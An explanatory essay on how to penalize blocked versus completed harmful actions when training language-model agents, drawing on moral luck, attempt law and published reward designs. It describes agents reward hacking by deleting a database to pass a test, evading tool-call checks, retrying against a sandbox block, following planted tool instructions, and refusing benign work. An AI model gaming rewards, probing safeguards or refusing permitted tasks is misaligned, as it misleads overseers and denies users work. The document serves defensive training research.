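Nagel's paper began as a reply to Bernard Williams, whose main example was a painter modelled on Gauguin. The painter leaves his family to pursue his art, and Williams held that only later success could justify the choice, though the painter couldn't know in advance that he would succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* rates Williams's argument as the weaker of the two. It also applies less well to the sandbox, because no result would justify deleting the orders table.

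One reply to Nagel separates what a person is responsible for from how much blame he deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Richards and Zimmerman accept that a murderer is responsible for a death and a failed murderer is not, but on this view both can be equally blameworthy. A trainer can apply this by recording attempts and completed harms separately and penalizing them equally.

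The other reply is that luck changes only what we can know about a person's fault. Nobody can see how determined an attacker was, so a death serves as evidence of determination. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis examines a version of this idea. Wholehearted attempts involve more planning and persistence, so they succeed more often than halfhearted ones, and punishing success is a rough way of punishing wholeheartedness. Lewis agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve heavier punishment, but he thinks success is very unreliable evidence of them. He compares the practice to giving older offenders longer sentences on the grounds that older people try harder on average. Even if age were better evidence than success, he argues, treating it as conclusive would be unjust.

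The trainer has a log of exactly how many times the agent tried a harmful action, so there is no reason to estimate that number from whether harm occurred. In a leaky sandbox, though, a completed harm can be quite good evidence of repeated tries. Suppose that half the episodes with a deletion command contain one try and half contain 20, and that each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the block. Harm then occurs in 5% of the single-try episodes and 64% of the 20-try episodes. About 93% of the harmful episodes therefore contain 20 tries, compared with 27% of the harmless ones.

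### How people punish accidents

Nagel quotes Adam Smith's observation that people accept in the abstract that results shouldn't affect merit, but let results affect their feelings in almost every particular case. Fiery Cushman and his colleagues tested this in 2009 with what they called the "trembling hand" game.

In one experiment, a player divided $10 between herself and a second player by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three. The choice of die therefore showed what the first player intended, while the result depended partly on luck. The second player could then add to the first player's earnings or take money away. Second players responded strongly to the result of the roll, even when it was clearly an accident. They also responded to the choice of die, more so when the intention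 was selfish than when it was generous.

In later work, Cushman has suggested that people punish accidents partly to teach, since a penalty tied to a visible result may make the other person more careful. This explanation is plausible among people who can't see each other's intentions. It is less helpful in a sandbox, where a blocked deletion leaves the table intact and so produces no visible harm to penalize.

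The experiment is relevant if a trainer sets penalties by asking people to rate episodes, or by using a judge model trained on such ratings. Raters will probably be too lenient toward blocked attempts because they can see that nothing happened. The trainer can reduce this leniency by showing raters the request and the proposed call but hiding the sandbox's reply.

### How legislators grade attempts

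Lippke's *Harm Matters* describes a debate among legal scholars over cases much like Nagel's, in which two people fire a gun and only one hits. Legislators have chosen quite different answers.

The Model Penal Code comes close to punishing attempts and completed crimes equally. Under section 5.05, an attempt usually has the same grade as the crime itself, but an attempt at a first-degree felony, the most serious grade, counts as a second-degree felony. The drafters reasoned that someone who tries and fails usually needs about as much correction as someone who succeeds. The same section lets a court reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the conduct was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person endangers the public. The standard example is sticking pins in a doll to kill an enemy.

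In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act sets the same maximum sentence for most attempts as for the completed crime, but judges can impose a lower sentence to reflect the lack of harm. Most American states punish attempts less severely than completed crimes. California sets the prison term for most attempts at half that for the completed crime.

| System | Most attempts | Attempted murder |
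|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Same grade as the crime | One grade lower, with an ordinary maximum of ten years instead of life |
| England and Wales | Same maximum as the crime | Life is the maximum, whereas for murder it is mandatory |
| California | Half the prison term | Life with the possibility of parole, if premeditated |

The Model Penal Code reduces the penalty for an attempt only when the attempted crime is among the most serious. A trainer has reason to do the opposite. Developers are likely to put their strongest blocks around the most destructive commands, so the harm almost never happens and the penalty for the attempt is usually the only one the agent receives.

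### Giving the agent a reason to stop

Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, gave a practical reason for punishing attempts less than completed crimes. Time often passes between starting a crime and finishing it, and a heavier punishment for finishing gives the offender a reason to stop. But legislators can also create this incentive by excusing people who give up, without reducing the sentence for those who fail or whom the police interrupt.

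The Model Penal Code gives a defense to a person who abandons an attempt, or otherwise prevents the crime, in circumstances that show a complete and voluntary change of purpose. The defense doesn't cover someone who stops because the crime turned out to be harder than expected or the risk of detection rose, or who merely postpones it. English law has no such defense, though a judge can consider a change of heart in sentencing. The Open Casebook chapter on attempts lists incentives for abandonment among several aims that courts try to balance.

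Shachar argues in *Wresting Control from Luck* that when Israel and the United States increased the penalties for attempts, legislators missed a chance to balance them by fully excusing people who stopped voluntarily. The defense of having stopped voluntarily seldom succeeds, which Shachar attributes to an unwarranted concern with whether the person's reasons for stopping were moral. A trainer can avoid that problem by judging only what the agent did.

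An agent in the sandbox already has some reason to stop before attempting harm. If it finds the production password and writes a deletion script but then repairs the code instead, it receives no penalty because it hasn't proposed a harmful call. Penalizing preparatory steps weakens this incentive, because the agent has already been penalized before it decides whether to make the call. A separate penalty for each harmful call gives the agent a reason to stop after one is blocked, since each further attempt adds to the total.

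A refund for stopping needs the Code's rule that the change of purpose must be voluntary. Suppose a blocked attempt costs 0.05, harm isn't scored, and the trainer refunds the charge if the agent gives up after a refusal and returns to the repair. With a 95% block, a repair worth 0.6 and a successful deletion worth 1, trying the deletion once would normally lose the agent 0.03 on average. With the refund, the agent pays only when the deletion gets through, and one try gains it

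$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.05 - 0.6) = 0.0175$$

With the refund, the agent's first try at the block carries no net penalty, which is what the attempt penalty was supposed to prevent. A refund is more reasonable if the agent withdraws the harm before anything stops it, such as by scheduling a deletion for midnight and canceling it an hour earlier. The refund must never exceed the original penalty. If the agent loses 0.05 for scheduling a deletion and gets 0.1 for canceling it, it can gain 0.05 each time it does both.

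### Lewis's lottery

Lewis considers people who have done everything they can to commit a crime. An agent whose deletion command has reached the block is in the same position. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and receives the death penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis can't find a good reason for the difference, since they are equally wicked and equally dangerous. The threat of punishment also can't deter hitting separately from shooting, because a person who shoots makes no further choice about whether to hit.

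Lewis then rejects several common defenses. Treating Dee more harshly may satisfy an angry public, and keeping a familiar system may avoid confusion, but he says these reasons are prudential and don't make the practice just. Another defense is that equal sentences would leave someone who missed with nothing to lose by shooting again. Lewis replies that courts can punish two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeds. In agent training, a separate penalty for each call solves the problem in the same way.

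Lewis also offers a defense of his own. He calls a punishment that exposes the offender to a risk of harm a penal lottery. Imagine that courts sentenced everyone who tried to kill to draw straws, with death for a short one. The odds would match the risk to the victim, so someone who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying would draw from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis then changes the lottery one step at a time:

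1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the results secret.
2. The official announces the results at once.
3. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes a conviction seriously.
4. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and the offender dies if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment.

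After the last change, the offender dies if his victim died and otherwise serves a short sentence, which is how Dee and Dum were punished. Lewis claims that none of the changes makes a significant difference to justice, so if the lottery is just, our practice is too.

Lewis isn't sure that the lottery is just. He imagines a debate in which one side argues that people who face the same odds receive equal treatment, as they do when we assign an indivisible burden by lot. The other side answers that one of them is dead and the other is free. Lewis thinks the first side wins the debate but the second is still somehow right. He ends by saying of our practice, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

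### A leaky sandbox as a lottery

If a block sometimes fails, penalizing only completed harm creates a penal lottery, in which chance decides which offenders are punished. If 20 episodes contain the same deletion command and the block stops it 95% of the time, on average one episode loses reward and the other 19 lose nothing. Adding an attempt penalty is like also giving every offender a short prison sentence, because every episode with the command then loses some reward.

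Lewis notes that his final version matches the offender's risk to the victim's without anyone having to measure it. Similarly, under the outcome penalty, a command with a 10% chance of passing the block receives twice the average penalty of one with a 5% chance, and the trainer doesn't need to know either figure.

The chance that a command gets past this particular block is the wrong risk for the trainer to base the penalty on. A command worded so that the block always stops it would get no penalty, even though it would destroy the orders table of a customer who has no block.

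Lewis's re-enactment is more useful. A trainer can apply it by replaying the call in a disposable copy of the database. A working deletion command destroys the copied table every time, so whether the original call happened to be blocked no longer affects the penalty. Lewis recognizes that needing a volunteer to stand in for the victim is a drawback of his version, but the trainer needs only another copy of the database.

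When chance decides which of two episodes gets the larger penalty, the unfairness matters little in training, but the random difference in penalties adds the noise that makes rare harms a poor training signal.

Chance also determines whether the model proposes the deletion at all, because each call is drawn at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Nagel cites a similar point by Joel Feinberg about people, that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as with a bullet's path. This kind of luck is useful in training because the update compares episodes with the deletion command to episodes without it, so it needs some of each.

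### When punishing attempts adds deterrence

Economists usually set aside what offenders deserve and ask how a penalty affects people's choices. *Punishing Attempts*, another section of the criminal law treatise, discusses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that penalties for failed attempts can deter people who aren't confident of success, since they may take the chance if failure goes unpunished. Hart raised and rejected the opposing argument that people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed, so a penalty for failing adds nothing to the penalty for succeeding.

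Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, treats the question as a calculation, in which a penalty deters if its expected size exceeds the benefit of the act. Let $d$ be the chance that the police catch the offender, $q$ the chance that the act causes harm, $s_H$ the sanction for harm and $s_A$ the sanction for a harmless attempt. In its simplest form,

$$\text{expected sanction} = d\,\big[q\,s_H + (1-q)\,s_A\big]$$

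Suppose a crime is worth 10 to the offender, the police catch half of all offenders, and the crime causes harm one time in five. If the heaviest possible sanction is 60 and courts punish only completed harm, the expected sanction is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 60 = 6$, less than the 10 the offender gains. Courts can't raise the sanction for harm, so they must also punish failed attempts. A sanction of 10 for failed attempts raises the expected sanction to $0.5 \times (0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 10) = 10$, so a sanction slightly above 10, about a sixth of the one for harm, is enough.

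Shavell argues that punishing attempts raises the chance of a sanction with fewer resources than catching more of the people who do harm. Punishing attempts takes even fewer resources in a sandbox, where the log already contains every blocked call.

A minimum reward limits how heavily a trainer can penalize a completed harm, just as a maximum sentence limits a court. Suppose no episode can score below −1. An agent that deletes the table and passes the test would otherwise score 1, so it can lose at most 2. If the block stops 99.9% of deletion commands, the outcome penalty averages at most 0.002 per attempt. An attempt penalty of 0.05 is at least 25 times that average and well within the limit of 2.

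The penalty limit also affects which harm an agent chooses. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, observes that when sanctions don't deter people altogether, they still influence which harmful act people commit. If deleting the orders table already receives the maximum penalty of 2, deleting the whole database receives the same penalty, so an agent that expects to gain from either has no reason to choose the less harmful one. The trainer therefore needs to set the penalties for lesser harms well below the limit.

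Shavell also argues that a court with full information about an act can work out the potential harm and impose the same sanction as if the harm had occurred. With imperfect information, the court should estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed, and a smaller sanction is sometimes right. Shavell counts any potentially harmful activity as an attempt, which is closer to the trainer's definition than to the criminal law's. A trainer who replays calls in a copy also has nearly full information, since the replay shows what each command would have done.

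### How training differs from punishment

Lewis tests each practice against four purposes of punishment: giving people what they deserve, expressing society's disapproval, deterring others and protecting the public from dangerous people. A trainer has little use for the first two. A training penalty makes the model less likely to write the same command again, which is closer to reforming an offender than to any of the four. Nagel's puzzle about blame and Lewis's worry about fairness therefore don't determine how large the penalty should be. The trainer wants to know what the agent will do, and a deletion command is the same evidence about that whether or not the block stopped it.

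The law also deters people who have never broken it, because they know about the penalty. A state can therefore save money on policing by catching half as many offenders and doubling the fine. The expected fine stays the same, and people who know both the fine and the chance of being caught have the same reason to obey. A model in training usually learns about a penalty only by receiving it, so if a run never includes a penalized deletion, the size of that penalty has no effect. This is another reason, besides noise, to prefer small, frequent penalties.

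Another difference is that Dum missed by luck, while the deletion failed because the trainer built a block. Ben-Shahar and Harel (1996) take a victim-centered view of attempt law in *Economics of the Law of Criminal Attempts*. In the sandbox, the trainer acts as both the potential victim who takes precautions and the court that sets the sentence. If only completed harm is penalized, improving the block weakens the training signal.

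The trainer may also have arranged the temptation, as ToolEmu's adversarial emulator does. American courts sometimes excuse a person if an officer induced him to commit a crime that he would not ordinarily have committed. One economic reason is that punishing him deters nothing he would ordinarily do. A trainer can worry less about this, because if the agent would never meet such an unusual temptation after training, the penalty only removes a tendency that would not have mattered. The risk is that the penalty also discourages legitimate commands that look similar, which is a reason to include tasks that require a legitimate deletion.

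### Setting the two prices

If the trainer can confirm by replay what a blocked call would have done, the best penalty for it is the full one, $r = 1$. The agent acts the same way whether its deletion is blocked or completed, and the differences that trouble Nagel and Lewis come from the block. Checking the final state of the database is still useful because it catches deletions that the detector missed. If the table is gone, the trainer applies the full penalty $F$ once, whether or not the call was flagged.

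If the trainer has to rely on a fallible detector, a smaller penalty for attempts is better, because some of the calls the detector flags are innocent, whereas the trainer can be nearly certain that a database table is missing. The table below sets the full penalty at 1 and keeps the earlier figures for the block, the repair and the deletion. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 0.7 wrong penalties for a ten-call repair judged by TS-Guard, and the other columns assume none.

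| Share $r$ that a blocked attempt pays | Average loss from one try at the block | Loss from using a command known to get through | Value of an honest repair after wrong charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lowering $r$ doesn't weaken the deterrent against a command that the agent knows will work, because only the full penalty applies to it. It does reduce what the agent loses by testing the block and the damage that false flags do to honest work. If blocked attempts and completed harms carry equal penalties, an honest repair is worth less than declining the task. At California's ratio of one half, the repair loses more than half of its value. At one tenth, the repair keeps most of its value, and the agent still loses four times as much by testing the block once as it would with no attempt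 penalty.

A tenth is only a rough guide, since the payoffs are invented and a real detector's errors will vary from task to task. A trainer can also use both penalties in one run. Each flagged call gets the low penalty at first, and the trainer replays as many of these calls as the computing budget allows. If the replay destroys the table, the trainer raises the penalty to the full amount, and if the table survives, the trainer removes it.

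## Writing the penalty into a language-model agent's reward

Researchers who train language-model agents have to put these choices into a formula. The formulas differ most in whether they use the call the agent wrote, the change the call made to the environment, or a judge's opinion of the whole episode. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 cover these options, and three of them have published figures for usefulness as well as safety.

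### Scoring the call

Sha and colleagues make the reward depend on the kind of request. They sort requests into benign, malicious and sensitive. A sensitive request is legitimate but could do damage, such as an administrator's request to delete a folder of temporary files. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before acting on sensitive ones. The reward is a product of ones and zeros:

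$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{case}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the agent ends its text properly and closes its reasoning section. $R_{\text{case}}$ depends on the request:

- For a benign request, it is 1 if the agent makes at least one well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation.
- For a malicious request, it is 1 if the agent makes no tool call and its reply contains a refusal.
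- For a sensitive request, it is 1 if the agent asks for confirmation and obeys the answer. The sandbox plays the user and says yes or no at random, so the agent has to read the reply.
- When a tool returns planted instructions, the agent has to warn the user and then obey the answer in the same way.

Under this reward, an agent that makes a call for a malicious request loses the 1 it would have earned by refusing, however much or little harm the call does. The weakness of penalizing the agent only once per episode is that, because the formula contains no negative numbers, the agent loses nothing by making ten more such calls after the first.

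Sha and colleagues also ran into evasion. In malicious cases, they first checked only for the marker that opens a tool call, and the model kept trying to call tools without writing the marker. They then trained a classifier to recognize refusals and required the final reply to contain one.

A DeepSeek model wrote the 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs in the training data. The team trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They evaluated them on their own tests, on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 agent tasks with safety risks, and on InjecAgent, where tool outputs contain hostile instructions. The "after" columns show results for models trained on threats from both users and tools.

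| Safety test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own malicious requests (higher is safer) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |

The near-perfect scores come from requests much like the training data, and the gains on the two outside tests are smaller and less even. Such training can also work narrowly. After training on user threats alone, the 14B model reached 88.8 on Agent-SafetyBench, but its InjecAgent score rose from 12.4 to 51.4, meaning it became far more likely to follow planted instructions. Adding tool threats fixed that but erased most of the gain on Agent-SafetyBench.

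### Replacing one verdict with a checklist

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an episode with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks that GPT-5.1 writes for each task. The checks cover tool use, arguments, the final reply and helpfulness. A check might forbid a particular tool or cap a payment. Ordinary programs run every check except one, in which a small model decides whether the reply is a refusal.

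Each part gets a score $r_i$ between −1 (every check failed) and 1 (every check passed), and the rubric score is their weighted average:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights depend on the type of task:

| Part of the rubric | Benign task | Sensitive task | Harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
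| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

An agent loses 0.6 if it leaves out its reasoning, which stops it from doing so as a shortcut. An episode that hits the length limit scores −0.5 regardless of what happened in it.

The tool-use checks are based on which tools the agent invoked, so a forbidden call lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not a sandbox blocks it. The size of this attempt penalty depends on the weights. Suppose the rubric uses all four parts, a forbidden call takes the tool-use part from 1 to −1, and the agent passes everything else. The call then lowers the reward by 1.0 in a harmful task, 0.59 in a sensitive one and 0.22 in a benign one.

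The low penalty for benign tasks is a problem in the database test. Suppose the trainer labels the task benign, the rubric forbids the deletion, the block fails to stop it, and the passing test satisfies the helpfulness checks. The agent then scores 0.78. An honest repair scores 1 when it succeeds and −0.33 when it fails, which averages 0.47 at the earlier success rate of six in ten, so deleting the table earns more reward on average. If the trainer labels the same task sensitive, the deletion scores 0.41 and the repair averages 0.76. The weights depend on how dangerous the request is, but here the request is harmless and the danger comes from the agent's choice of method.

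The flat −0.5 for unfinished episodes has a loophole as well. An agent that has failed every check in a harmful task would score −1 if it finished, so it scores higher by writing until it reaches the limit. The published results don't show a model doing this deliberately, but a trainer can close the loophole by subtracting the penalty whether or not the episode ends properly.

Loye and colleagues trained three models on 2,353 tasks. They also retrained the same models with an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' reward that omits the confirmation step, so their paper offers the most useful comparison of reward designs among the four. The risk column averages four scores for harm or successful attacks. Usefulness is accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model makes the right function call.

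| Model | Reward | Average risk (%) | BFCL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No safety training | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| | Call rule | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| | Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | No safety training | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| | Call rule | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| | Rubric | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | No safety training | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| | Call rule | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| | Rubric | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The rubric is clearly safer than the simple call rule on Qwen3-8B and about as safe on Qwen3-14B. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the call rule left the model unable to use tools, and the same thing happened in two more runs with different random seeds. The rule's lower risk score on that model is therefore weak evidence of safer behavior, since an agent that can't call tools has little ability to do harm.

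Scoring calls probably doesn't fully explain that collapse, because GLM-4.7-Flash also collapsed when trained against a separate safety model's verdict. Loye and colleagues attribute the collapse to coarse rewards. The task mix may also have contributed. Of the 2,353 tasks, 2,000 were harmful and only 118 benign, so an agent that refuses everything earns full reward on 85% of the tasks under the call rule.

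The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may then have kept the model there. GRPO runs the same request several times, eight in this case, and compares each episode with the others in its group. Once a model has stopped calling tools altogether, all eight episodes of a benign task score zero, so the update can't favor one over another.

Loye and colleagues also removed one part of the rubric at a time when training Qwen3-8B. Safety, measured as 100 minus the average risk, was 84.1 with the full rubric, 78.4 without the tool-use checks and 72.1 without the checks on the reply. Removing the argument checks raised safety to 90.3 but cut BFCL accuracy by 3.8 points. Checking only the calls therefore misses a good deal of the risk, at least on these benchmarks.

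Rubrics written by a model also tend to be too lenient. When people revised the rubrics for 200 tasks, scores fell overall.

### Comparing whole episodes

A judge that reads an entire episode can detect things that a list of forbidden calls doesn't cover, such as how far the agent went before it stopped. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method based on that idea. At each step, the agent writes a plan, may add an explicit safety check, and then calls a tool, answers, or calls a refusal tool that ends the episode.

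The judge is a language model that sees two complete episodes of the same task and says which is better, or that they are equal. Four episodes make a group, and each gets 1 point for a win against another member and half a point for a tie. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{judge}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\left(0, \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{judge}}$ runs from 0 to 3, $r_{\text{format}}$ from 0 to 2, and $L$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the agent writes in a turn.

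Two episodes can end in the same refusal even though one agent refused immediately and the other followed a planted instruction until it gave up at the login page. An outcome penalty treats them alike if no harm occurred. The judge can prefer the early refusal, as a trainer would want from an attempt penalty, without a list of forbidden steps written in advance. Under the judge's instructions, the agent must refuse harmful requests immediately, must not refuse benign ones, and should favor helpful completion in doubtful cases.

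The drawback is that the trainer can't set the size of the penalty for an attempt. Suppose the sandbox refuses every deletion in four episodes of the database test. In the first, the agent repairs the code at once. In the second, it tries a deletion and then repairs the code. In the third, it tries five wordings of the deletion before the repair, and in the fourth, it declines the task. A judge with those instructions might well rank the episodes in that order, which would give them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The average is 1.5, so the update would reinforce the second episode, including its blocked deletion.

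If the fourth agent had also repaired the code at once, the scores would be 2.5, 1, 0 and 2.5, and the update would discourage the same episode. This can happen with any method that subtracts a group average, but a fixed penalty lets the trainer widen the gap between a clean repair and one that follows a blocked deletion. In a ranking without ties, neighboring places are always one point apart, whether the worse agent tried to destroy a table or only explained itself badly.

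In one training run, the judge also favored the episode it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomize the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves some noise in every group.

They trained on Agent-SafetyBench and tested elsewhere. On AgentHarm, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09 for harm, half the 0.18 of the untrained model, and refused 87% of harmful requests instead of 74%. To see whether the comparisons mattered, they trained the same model with a judge that reads one episode at a time:

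| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge reads one episode | Judge compares two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Harmful requests refused | 79% | 87% |
| Direct injection attacks that succeed | 51% | 42% |
| Benign tasks completed on Agent Security Bench | 89% | 84% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that pairwise rewards are essential, but their experiment doesn't establish this. It used a single model, and the judge in the left column could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A judge that graded single episodes on a finer scale might have closed much of the gap. The model also completed somewhat less work with the pairwise judge.

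### Scoring only actions that run

The closest thing to an outcome reward among the four is Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, a simulated company network in which the agent responds to a break-in. It reads logs, alerts and emails while another model plays the attacker. It can cut off a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Each of these steps stops the attacker if the target is right and disrupts legitimate work if it is wrong. The reward has four parts:

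- Each correct step to contain the attack earns 1, and each wrong one costs 0.5, up to a cap for each category.
- Each correct detail about the attack earns 1, and each one left unknown costs 0.5.
- Each time the agent follows planted text, it loses 2.
- Every step costs 0.1, which discourages delay.

Barnes counts containment only when the agent carries it out and the simulated network changes, to stop agents from earning reward for claims in their reports. The simulator runs every containment action, so the rule doesn't show how an agent would learn if a sandbox refused its calls.

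The penalty for following planted text applies when a call's arguments contain a name that appeared only in that text. Because the check matches wording, it would miss an agent that followed the instruction without using the name.

The prices in *OpenSec* encourage guessing. Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance $q$ that a machine is compromised. Cutting it off is worth $q - 0.5(1-q) - 0.1$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds 40%. Once the agent has reached the cap on wrong steps, further mistakes are free and the threshold drops to 10%. (Barnes himself points out that the caps let an agent score well by trying everything.)

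Barnes tested four models over 40 episodes each and found that higher rewards went with worse judgment. GPT-5.2 had the highest reward, 3.46, although it took at least one wrong containment step in 97% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72% of episodes and had the lowest reward, 2.76. Training on this reward without changes would push a model toward GPT-5.2's behavior.

*OpenSec* includes one small training run, in which Barnes trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the four parts. Barnes says the trained model acts less often but not more accurately. It took a containment step in 75% of episodes and a wrong one in 70%, so about 93% of the episodes in which it acted included a mistake. The comparable figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 85%. Barnes doesn't give figures for the same model before training, so it is hard to tell how the reward changed its behavior.

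None of the four papers trains the same model once with an attempt penalty and once with an outcome penalty. The comparisons by Loye and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues instead vary how finely the grader scores an episode. The case for scoring blocked attempts therefore still rests mainly on the calculations in the earlier sections.

### OpenAI's advice on graders

At least one large developer, OpenAI, favors scoring attempts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

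According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, three of the guidelines concern the reward. Developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, unintended shortcuts that earn a high score. They should tune graders to penalize models that try to exploit or hack the test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

The first two have different effects, as the database test shows. Suppose the trainer notices the shortcut and gives no reward for a test that passes because the table is gone. An agent that deletes the table with a command the block misses then loses the 0.6 it could have earned from a repair, whereas before it came out 0.4 ahead. That is a large change, and it requires no penalty. But withholding the reward doesn't discourage blocked attempts, which need a separate penalty.

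The advice about reasoning conflicts with MOSAIC, whose judge reads everything the agent wrote, including its plans and safety checks. Agarwal and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this helped training converge and helped the judge identify the agent's intent. OpenAI's position looks stronger for this purpose, because grading the reasoning would make it less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

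Loye and colleagues take a middle course. They deduct 0.6 when the agent gives no reasoning, which is less risky than grading the content of the reasoning.

OpenAI also says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. If a developer with OpenAI's resources doesn't expect its containment to hold every time, other trainers should not assume that theirs will.

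### Needless refusal

A penalty can also teach an agent to stop working. The published figures show this happening, though not every time. The clearest case is Sha and colleagues' 14B model:

| Usefulness test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own utility test | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

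According to the abstract, training preserved strong utility, and the paper supports this with the 7B model's small drop on BFCL. But both models lost at least 20 points on BFCL-Live, and the 14B model also lost 28 points on the main BFCL test. Scores improved only on the paper's own test.

The reward may explain the split. On a benign request, the agent is rewarded for any well-formed call, even if it chose the wrong tool or didn't finish the job, whereas BFCL measures whether the call is correct. Some of the loss may also come from models that learned to ask for confirmation when the test required a call.

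Loye and colleagues' version of the same rule lowered Qwen3-14B's BFCL score by only about 4 points. They used different starting models and training data and removed the confirmation step, so the size of the drop doesn't depend on the rule alone.

BFCL measures whether an agent can make correct calls, and an agent can fail it without refusing anything. AgentHarm gives a more direct measure, because it pairs each malicious task with a benign one of similar difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues report refusals on both:

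| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Benign tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% and 87% | 13% and 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% and 89% | 13% and 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% and 88% | 43% and 19% |

MOSAIC made Phi-4, which had refused nearly half of all harmless tasks, more willing to help, but Phi-4 also accepted a few more harmful tasks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused nearly twice as many harmless tasks after training and improved by three points on harmful ones. The judge's instructions were the same for all three models, so a trainer can't predict from the wording of a reward whether a given model will become more or less cautious. That seems to depend on how the model behaved before training.

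Another problem with combining several deductions is that the largest may not be the one the trainer cares about. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 1,172 tokens per turn on benign AgentHarm tasks. At that length, MOSAIC's length penalty is $(1172-400)/400 = 1.93$, while a perfect result from the judge is worth 3. The model could therefore gain a lot of reward by writing less, and after training it wrote 262 tokens per turn.

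The model completed 85% of benign tasks on Agent Security Bench, up from 44%, because it stopped getting stuck in long loops of reasoning. But it also almost stopped using the explicit safety check that MOSAIC is designed to teach, running it on 0.1% of turns. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the model's rigid style of reasoning. The length penalty is at least as likely an explanation, since the check adds tokens and the judge doesn't require it.

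*OpenSec* also penalizes caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about ten steps before its first containment action, compared with seven or eight for the other models, and made the fewest mistakes. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the extra investigation lowered its reward by up to 0.3.

### A reward for the database test

The pieces can now go into one formula for the agent that has to make the orders test pass:

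$$R = T - C - 0.1\,U - 0.5\,D$$

| Term | What it is | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1 if the test passes and the production records are all still there, otherwise 0 | A passing test alone would pay for the deletion |
| $C$ | The number of unauthorized harmful calls that the trainer has confirmed, by replaying them in a copy or by finding records missing at the end | A confirmed attempt is the same evidence about the agent whether or not the block stopped it, so it pays the full price |
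| $U$ | The number of calls that a judge flagged and nobody replayed | The judge makes mistakes, so an unconfirmed flag costs a tenth as much |
| $D$ | 1 if the agent declines although the trainer knows that a repair is possible | Without it, refusing everything is a safe way to avoid the other charges |

Each call counts once, under either $C$ or $U$. If replay shows that a flagged call was harmless, the trainer drops it from the count. The comparison should look for the order records anywhere in the database, under any table name, so that the agent isn't penalized for replacing the table with a repaired copy. If records are missing at the end and no call was flagged, $C$ is 1.

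The episodes that have come up so far score as follows:

| Episode | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent repairs the code and the test passes | 1 |
| The agent asks to delete the table, accepts a no and repairs the code | 1 |
| The agent tries to repair the code and fails | 0 |
| The agent declines the task | −0.5 |
| The block stops one deletion, nobody replays it, and the agent repairs the code | 0.9 |
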